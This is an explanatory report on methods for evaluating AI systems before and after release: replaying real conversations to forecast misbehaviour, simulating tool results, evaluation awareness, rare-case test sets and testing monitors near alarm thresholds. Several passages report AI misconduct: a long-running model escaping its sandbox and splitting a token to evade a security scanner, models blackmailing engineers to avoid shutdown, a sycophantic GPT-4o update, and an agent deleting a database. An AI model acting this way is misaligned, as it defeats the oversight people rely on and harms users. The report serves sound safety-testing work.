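The date of the forecasts matters here. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts were blind to the results, but they were not entirely made before release. Once the team had seen the outcomes, it found two mistakes. One had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look worse.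 The p-values at each stage were:

| Forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.657 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the final result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory because of the late corrections, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The forecasts actually made before the release had no statistically clear advantage over either alternative. But a test on only nine categories is weak, so the March result is also compatible with a real advantage.

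The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts almost entirely because of three kinds of content. In one, help with non-violent crimes, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the challenging prompts and GPT-5.4 failed none. Based on GPT-5.4's result, the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

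Assuming no change is hard to improve on because many of the rates hardly changed. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Where it changed less, the simulation was closer in only 3 of 9, because its errors were larger than the change itself. This is encouraging because large changes matter most to a developer, but the developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, and so can't use this result to choose between the two forecasts.

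### Imperfect simulation and changed inputs

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from those in the product, or because people give the new model different inputs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations after release. For any kind of misbehaviour, the ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

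The first factor on the right compares simulated and real replies to GPT-5.4's own users, so it measures how realistic the simulation is. The second keeps the model and the simulation the same and changes only the prefixes, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The two factors can have opposite effects and partly cancel.

Unrealistic simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation contributed at least a factor of 8 to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

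Developers might reduce the effect of changed inputs by using only the most recent conversations. The researchers sampled from long periods, hoping to average out seasonal changes. They later found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new standing instructions to the model.

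Simulating both the old and new models and comparing the results can reduce the effect of an unrealistic simulation, since an error that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.4 data, this method seems to help only sometimes. Simulated harassment fell by about 3% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 63.4, so this forecast is much closer than the simulated 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction lowers the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real rate of 110.2.

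For GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, with little change on average. OpenAI identified the changes at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. If there were 20 categories and none had really changed, a test like this could be expected to flag up to two by chance. On GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulation's median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

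OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also included forecasts for GPT-5.5, with a warning about sometimes significant biases. But OpenAI then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. Developers have to keep the old measuring procedure until the results are in so that this comparison, the last step of the method, stays meaningful.

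### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because most of what the model needs is in the conversation. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Reconstructing that state is often impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

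Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool results instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, using records from GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.5. The simulating model could consult:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands for real;
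- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only versions of network services.

To check how realistic the results were, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same opening, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time, so a newer model may detect simulations that an older one misses.

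Realistic-looking endings are only useful if they also produce the right failure rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 reran its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that it would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of its real use inside the company later showed increases of similar size. This result supports the method, but the prediction was somewhat easier than one made from the old model's traffic alone, because some of the prefixes came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. More recently, OpenAI simulated over 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which got roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

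All of these counts depend on a monitor that rates each task from 0 to 4 for severity. To test how it would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed known kinds from the monitor's instructions one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4 at the time, so the simulation could reproduce a new and serious failure without anyone seeing it.

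### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use, a problem called *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replayed conversations should contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones, because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, or thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

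| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Across the conventional evaluations, including mathematics and question answering, GPT-5.2 classed 98.9% to 100% of the conversations as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to come mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help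 with schoolwork.

These results are good evidence that ordinary replayed chats don't look like tests to GPT-5.2. They are weaker evidence about a new model before release, because GPT-5.2 was responding to prefixes from its own conversations. A new model would be given its predecessor's replies as if they were its own, and a sufficiently capable one might detect that it would not have written them.

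### Testing without access to private conversations

Only the developer has recent conversations to replay, but outsiders can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

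This is better than one might expect from such old conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate close to the real one. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A tester using WildChat can therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but can't reliably tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 50,000.

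Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour that involves tools or longer tasks as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, and seeing it helps a grader recognise deception. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

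Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to draw out serious misalignment, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday chats also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also raise a less hopeful explanation, that ordinary failures such as making things up largely determine Petri's scores too. In that case, we can learn little about rare and serious failures from either ranking.

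It is also unclear how well WildChat would predict the failure rates of other developers' models. Its conversations came from people using OpenAI's models, and the researchers could check the forecasts only against ChatGPT's real traffic.

### What a sample of past use leaves out

OpenAI does not expect the method, as used in these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 prefixes would miss a failure at that rate about 37% of the time. Even if the sample contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 67,000, by the rule of three. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling, which would allow them to measure somewhat rarer failures.

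Some uses never enter the sample, however large it is. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, access through other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for ChatGPT describe only the remaining traffic. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats or refuse to share their data, so the sample may underrepresent the requests that most worry safety testers.

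Heavier sampling also can't find failures that depend on something new. If the old model could not operate a bank account, few of its users will have asked it to, and replaying their conversations won't show how the new model handles money. Old conversations can also miss failures caused by a new tool, a world event or a change in who uses the product. The four models in the study were similar enough for old conversations to be a reasonable guide, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming this would hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do. To find failures that depend on something new, the tester has to write or collect inputs that past users never sent.

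## Building a test set of rare cases that matter

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations with the clinic's chatbot comes from a parent who has already given a child a cold remedy and asks how much paracetamol to add. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, and the chatbot overlooks this in 20% of such conversations. A random conversation therefore has a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in this failure. A test of 1,000 random inputs finds it with probability

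$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 2\%$$

whereas 30 questions of this particular kind find it with probability

$$1-0.8^{30} \approx 99.9\%$$

A random test would need about 335,000 inputs to do as well.

About six of the 30 answers will be dangerous, a 20% failure rate for this kind of question. The case's contribution to the chatbot's overall failure rate also depends on how often the question comes up. That contribution is $0.2 \times 1/10{,}000$, or 20 failures per million uses. The tester can't learn how often the question comes up from the 30 test questions, because the tester chose how many to write. The test also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate for such questions. With six failures in 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. If all 30 answers had been safe, the rate could still have been about 10%, by the rule of three.

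### Listing the cases

The tester begins by listing kinds of case that might matter, and published incidents are an obvious source. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. There was no attacker in 92 of the events, and 87 of those did real harm.

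Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check what InjecAgent, an existing benchmark, covers. All 1,054 of its tests hide an attacker's instructions in a tool's output, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

Incident counts can't show how often incidents happen, because they depend on who chose to publish, and nobody knows how many times agents did the same work without trouble. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 events in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis. They warn against using their counts to set priorities for tests, and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

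An incident report states what went wrong, which a test input must not reveal. *LITMUS* (2026), which concerns identifying the risks of proposed uses of AI, used a language model to rewrite anonymised incidents as generic uses in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A tester could do the same with the Replit incident, for example by giving the agent write access to a database, an instruction to change nothing, and an error message that deleting a table would clear.

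Usage logs show how often people make each kind of request. A tester can search them for drug names, conversations where users complained, and kinds of request that appear only a few times.

Experts can add cases that have never happened. A pharmacist would probably think of the cold remedy without seeing a report about it. It helps to give the expert a list of everything the chatbot can do and ask, for each item, what the worst wrong answer would be and which circumstances would make it likely.

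### Weak subgroups behind a good average

A tester who already has results can look for groups of inputs on which the system does badly. A high average score can hide such groups because common inputs dominate the average. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem *hidden stratification* and demonstrated it with models that read X-rays.

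Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They used a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions but no finer detail. A radiologist reviewed a standard model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain, and the team measured the model's performance on each group separately.

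They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC was still 0.87. The model had apparently learned to look for the drain, so it did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and most need the diagnosis.

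For a set of hip X-rays, a radiologist instead drew up a list of subgroups and labelled each fracture. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, and that about 7 of them were in the neck of the bone, although fractures there made up only 13% of the total.

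Poor results on a subgroup aren't always important. In a third dataset, of bones and joints, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. One likely reason is that the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the model learned from many wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap matters much to patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

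Later work has found larger gaps. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the share of retinopathy (damage to the retina) cases that models missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, and by 3 points between the sexes. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark out relevant subgroups within a test set and evaluate each one separately. This requires records of details such as the patient's age and the scanner used, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records developers have don't always match the failures that matter to doctors.

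### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

*Slice finding* is the automatic search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes well-known methods, such as Domino and Spotlight, that represent each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together, then look for clusters where the model makes many mistakes.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on their X-rays. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the cluster with the higher error rate showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the lower one. A reviewer comparing the two clusters would probably have spotted the pattern. But the method did not separate the known subgroups well on the X-rays of bones and joints.

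The result depends on which features the method clusters. *AIA²* (2026) combines the content of each input with the model's predictions. Using only content would ignore how the model behaves, and using only predictions would group unrelated inputs. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how the image was taken. If one of these differences causes mistakes, the network's own features may contain little information about it.

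People still have to decide whether the inputs in a cluster belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced this work for models that detect toxic comments. Their algorithm chooses which mistakes to show a reviewer, favouring those whose group is most uncertain. On several groups, it reached competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels.

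Any search through many groups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model fails on 5% of inputs whatever the subject, and a tester examines 20 groups of 30 inputs each. There is about a 27% chance that at least one group has five or more failures, an apparent failure rate of at least 17%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by comparing each group with randomly chosen groups of the same size, then using examples set aside beforehand to check any group that stands out. In one trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables. It got 65% wrong when the answer required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and the method confirmed this difference. The method confirmed no weak groups in samples from two public benchmarks.

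That second result is weak evidence that the benchmarks contain none. In simulations with similar numbers of examples, the method confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and it reached about 80% only when the difference reached 36 to 47 points. A tester who suspects a particular subgroup should therefore collect more examples of it instead of searching a small test set again.

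### Ranking the cases

The list will probably be too long to test everything thoroughly. To rank the cases, the tester can estimate the expected harm per use from each,

$$s \times f \times h$$

where $s$ is the case's share of use, $f$ the chance that the system fails on it, and $h$ the harm from one failure. Suppose the clinic's estimates are as follows, with wrong opening hours again counting as one unit of harm:

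| Kind of case | Share of use | Chance of failure | Harm per failure | Harm per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child has already had a remedy containing the same drug | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| User hints at having taken an overdose | 1 in 1 million | 30% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Mild-sounding symptoms that need care the same day | 1 in 2,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Opening hours on a public holiday | 1 in 500 | 30% | 1 | 600 |

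Holiday opening hours account for about 95% of the failures but rank last. The overdose case would rank below the mild-sounding symptoms if its true share were 1 in 10 million, so the clinic should test both.

The test is meant to measure the chance of failure, so at this stage the tester can only guess it, perhaps from the previous model's results or by trying five or ten inputs of each kind. The tester shouldn't remove a severe case from the list just because the system passed these few tests, since so few can miss a rare failure.

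The tester can also use the guessed failure rate $f$ to decide how many inputs to prepare. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about $3/f$ inputs, which is 15 for the cold remedies and 150 for the mild-sounding symptoms.

### Writing inputs that resemble real ones

Real messages from the logs make the best test inputs, once someone has removed the personal details. If a case never appears in the logs, the tester can take a real conversation and replace only the medicine and the question, keeping the typing errors and irrelevant remarks. The inputs also need variety, because 30 rewordings of a question about one brand of cold remedy won't reveal that the chatbot fails to recognise another brand.

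Invented scenarios can change how a model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, studied tests in which AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. A model can also recognise an invented scenario as a test, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all the conventional evaluations in the previous section.

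To check for such problems, the tester can mix written inputs with real ones and ask someone who handles these messages at work to pick out the written ones. If that person does better than chance, the tester can ask what clues they used and fix those. The tester can also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the assistant's name, and see whether the failure rate changes. If the logs contain even a few real examples of the case, the tester should run those too and compare the results.

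### Cases nobody thought of

A list of rare cases leaves out the ones its writers didn't imagine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed in a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and submitted the results to the repository.

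On another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

OpenAI says its evaluations were meant for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so they never looked for a way out. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

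Sometimes people have thought of a case but left it out of the test set. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

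A test set can omit conditions of use as well as kinds of request. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff. The failure occurred only in sessions that people had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A few test sessions with a pause of over an hour might well have exposed it.

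These incidents suggest varying the conditions as well as the topics, including how long the model works, how long the user is away and which tools the model has. People who did not build the system should add to the list, and the developer should take their doubts seriously even when they are vague. The tester still needs a random sample of real use so that they can bound how often unknown kinds of failure occur, as Li and colleagues do. To catch failures that the tests miss, the developer can begin with a small, closely monitored release and add each new failure to the list.

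### Cases chosen because an older model failed

A test set of prompts on which an earlier model failed makes the next model look better than it is, partly because the earlier model failed on some of them by chance. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts on the old model, once each. The model has an 80% chance of failing on each of 50 prompts and a 5% chance on each of the other 950. It fails on about 88 prompts, which become the test set. If the same model answers those 88 again, it will fail on only about 34, so its failures will seem to have fallen by 61% even though the model hasn't changed.

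Rerunning the old model on the selected prompts removes this illusion. But the comparison still favours the new model, because the set may miss that model's weak points. It's better to use old failures only to identify kinds of case, to write new inputs for each kind, and to include severe kinds that the old model handled well.

Waymo's driverless cars show why the last point matters. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, the software classified some Waymo cars waiting behind a school bus with its stop arm out as blocking the bus, and they drove past it. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations.

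The feature had not caused this behaviour under earlier software, so a test set made only from earlier failures would probably have missed it. A list of the worst situations would almost certainly have included a stopped school bus. Waymo noticed the first known case through monitoring and had corrected the software in all its cars by 17 November.

In January 2026, however, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. This time it had prompted a remote agent in Michigan, who replied "No", according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. A test that only replayed the autumn's incidents would have missed this. A test of whether the cars stop for school buses has to include the remote agents and vary the ways a car might decide to go.

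### Sets that developers train against

A developer who knows what is in a test can train the model on similar cases, and the score may improve much more than the model's behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with three scenarios that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, which it did 22% of the time on average. After they trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell to 15%. When the training examples also included more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

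But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that used other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

A very different set of training examples, in which users faced ethical dilemmas of their own and asked the assistant for advice, worked better. These examples produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

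OpenAI reports more success with its long-running model, for which better results on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures, and it trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, which may have improved behaviour well beyond the tested cases. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think training directly on the test cases is sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's safety training.

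The tester can tell a narrow fix from a broad one by keeping some cases secret from the developer, ideally whole kinds of case. If the developer trains on 20 of the 30 cold-remedy questions, the chatbot will probably improve on the other 10 even if it has learned only about cold remedies. The tester could instead hold back questions about two painkillers that contain the same drug under different brand names. If the chatbot improved on cold remedies but not on painkillers, that would suggest it still doesn't check for duplicate ingredients. Once the tester reports the painkiller failures, the developer can train on those too, so the next test needs a different pair of medicines.

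## Testing a monitor near its alarm threshold

Someone testing a monitor can also choose inputs by the scores it gives them. Suppose a monitor gives every request to the clinic's chatbot a danger score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.8 or above. A small change to the monitor could alter the outcome for a request that scores 0.79, but not for one that scores 0.02. Testing inputs near the threshold is therefore an efficient way to find out what a small change does, but it reveals very little about dangerous requests that score 0.02.

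### Which verdicts an update can change

Suppose the developer replaces the monitor with a faster version whose scores differ from the old ones by at most 0.02. A request that used to score 0.5 now scores between 0.48 and 0.52, so it still raises no alarm. In general, let $s(x)$ be the old score of input $x$, $t$ the alarm threshold and $d$ the largest change in any score. An input that scored at least $t+d$ still scores at least $t$ after the update, and an input that scored below $t-d$ still scores below $t$. The verdict can change only if

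$$t-d \le s(x) < t+d$$

which here means an old score from 0.78 up to 0.82.

If 0.1% of requests score near the alarm threshold, a sample of 1,000 typical requests will contain about one of them on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. The old and updated monitors could disagree on every request near the threshold and still agree on 99.9% of all requests. Near-perfect agreement on typical inputs is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. If the old monitor raises an alarm on 0.1% of requests, a broken update that never raises an alarm will also agree with it 99.9% of the time.

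A test inside the band is much more informative. Suppose the tester draws 300 logged requests at random from the band, and the update changes none of their verdicts. By the rule of three, the update changes at most about 1% of verdicts in the band, or 1 in 100,000 of all verdicts. The tester would need 300,000 typical requests to reach the same bound. The bound depends on drawing at random from the log, because requests written to score about 0.8 wouldn't support a claim about real traffic.

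Comparing verdicts doesn't require labels, since the tester only has to run both versions of the monitor on the same inputs. If this takes little compute, the tester can run them on a whole day's log and list every verdict that changed. The tester needs labels only to judge whether the changes are improvements. The total number of alarms isn't enough to judge this, because an update could lose 50 true alarms and add 50 false ones, leaving the total unchanged.

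The argument's weak point is $d$, which the tester usually has to guess. If the tester compares scores on 1,000 typical requests and none changes by more than 0.02, the scores of up to 0.3% of requests could still change by more than that, which is three times as many requests as the band contains. A faster implementation of the same calculation may well keep the changes small, but retraining the monitor could move some scores from 0.95 to 0.05.

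Updating the system that a monitor watches can also change the monitor's scores substantially. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that predict whether a robot arm will fail at its task, using recordings of 434 real runs. On the task they had fitted the monitor to, a failing run outscored a successful one 62% of the time. When they switched to a different task or a new version of the robot's model, this fell to about 54%, barely better than guessing. Moving the alarm threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

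Changing a monitor's alarm threshold slightly has the same effect as shifting every score by the same amount in the opposite direction, and it can matter a great deal. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) describe a monitor for image classifiers on small devices. It computes eight simple features of each prediction, such as the image's contrast and the classifier's confidence, and flags the prediction if any feature falls outside its normal range. They set the ranges so that the monitor would flag about 1% of ordinary images.

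They then damaged the classifier by flipping random bits in its weights. In one case, its accuracy fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the monitor flagged 66.6% of its predictions. An earlier version of the monitor, which rounded the limits of each range outward to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, flagged only 2.0% of the same predictions. A test on ordinary images from the undamaged classifier would have made the rounding look harmless. The version without rounding flags only about 1% of those predictions and the rounded version can't flag more, so the two must agree about 99% of the time.

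### Failures that score as plainly harmless

Suppose the monitor handles 1,000,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful:

| Score | Requests | Harmful requests | Requests per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold (alarm) | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Just under the threshold | 9,000 | 30 | 300 |
| Low | 990,000 | 20 | 49,500 |

The monitor raises an alarm on 50 of the 100 harmful requests, so its true recall is 50%. A tester who checks only the alarms and the requests just under the threshold finds 80 harmful requests. The monitor caught 50 of those, so the tester calculates a recall of 62.5%. If the tester checked only the alarms, they would find no misses and calculate a recall of 100%.

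In medicine, this is called *verification bias*. Suppose doctors screen people for a cancer with a blood test and take biopsies only from those who test positive. They learn how many of the positives have cancer, but they never count the people with cancer who tested negative. If they assume that everyone without a biopsy is healthy, the blood test will seem to detect every cancer. To correct the bias, they also have to examine some of the people who tested negative.

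For the monitor, this means labelling a random sample of the low-scoring requests, where the tester will find only one harmful request per 49,500 labels on average. Suppose the tester labels all 10,000 requests in the top two rows of the table and another 10,000 with low scores. The low-scoring sample has an 82% chance of containing nothing harmful. In that case, by the rule of three, there could still be up to 297 harmful requests among all the low scores, and the tester could say only that the monitor's recall is between 13% and 62.5%. Dividing the labels differently among the bands can narrow this range.

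A worse monitor can also look better when the tester doesn't examine requests with low scores. Suppose an update lowers the scores of 15 of the 30 harmful requests just under the threshold, so that they fall among the unexamined requests. The monitor still catches 50 of the 100 harmful requests, but those 15 scores are less accurate than before. The tester finds 65 harmful requests instead of 80, so measured recall rises from 62.5% to 77%.

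Near-threshold inputs do show what the developer would gain by lowering the threshold. Lowering it far enough to include the middle row of the table would raise recall to 80%, but it would also raise the number of alarms from 1,000 to 10,000. Reviewers would have to check 299 more false alarms for each additional harmful request they caught. If this is too much work, the developer needs a better monitor.

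Checking just below the threshold works best when the cases a monitor misses still score fairly high. When OpenAI's monitor for coding agents underrated a serious kind of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't mention, it usually gave a 2 instead of a 3, so reviewers who also read the cases rated 2 would have found most of the misses.

Deliberate attacks are less likely to leave such traces. Sateesan and Dushku altered images slightly so that the classifier would mislabel them. Their monitor flagged 1.3% of the 3,233 mislabelled images from one simple attack, hardly more than the share it flags among ordinary images. The eight features apparently contain almost no information about this attack, so adjusting the alarm threshold slightly would not help much. A person who hides a harmful request in a code or a story is also trying to get a low score, so a tester has to look for such requests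 with rare-case inputs or red-teaming.

### A test set with every action labelled

A tester can avoid the bias by labelling the whole test set, if it is small enough. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues did this in *ScopeJudge* (2026) for AI agents that look for security holes in clients' computer systems. These agents may attack only systems the client has authorised. A second model, the judge, checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any it considers out of scope. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 actions in 100 agent sessions, whether or not a judge would have blocked them. By majority vote, 7.7% of the actions were violations.

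The complete labels reveal failures that checking only the blocked actions would have missed. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged actions using only a general policy, without the user's request, it caught just 1.6% of the violations, even though 54.5% of the actions it blocked were real violations. These figures imply that it blocked about 11 actions, 6 of them correctly, and let through about 371 violations. When the user's request was included, it caught 94% of them.

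Caldwell and colleagues could have collected more violations by choosing sessions that contained many of them. They kept the natural rate because a higher one would have distorted the judges' *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are violations, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

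The open-weight model GLM-5.2, given the user's request and a list of the agent's earlier actions, had a recall of 87.2% and a precision of 50.1%. Its false-alarm rate must then have been about 7.2%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision at other rates of violation would be:

| Share of actions that are violations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 7.7% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

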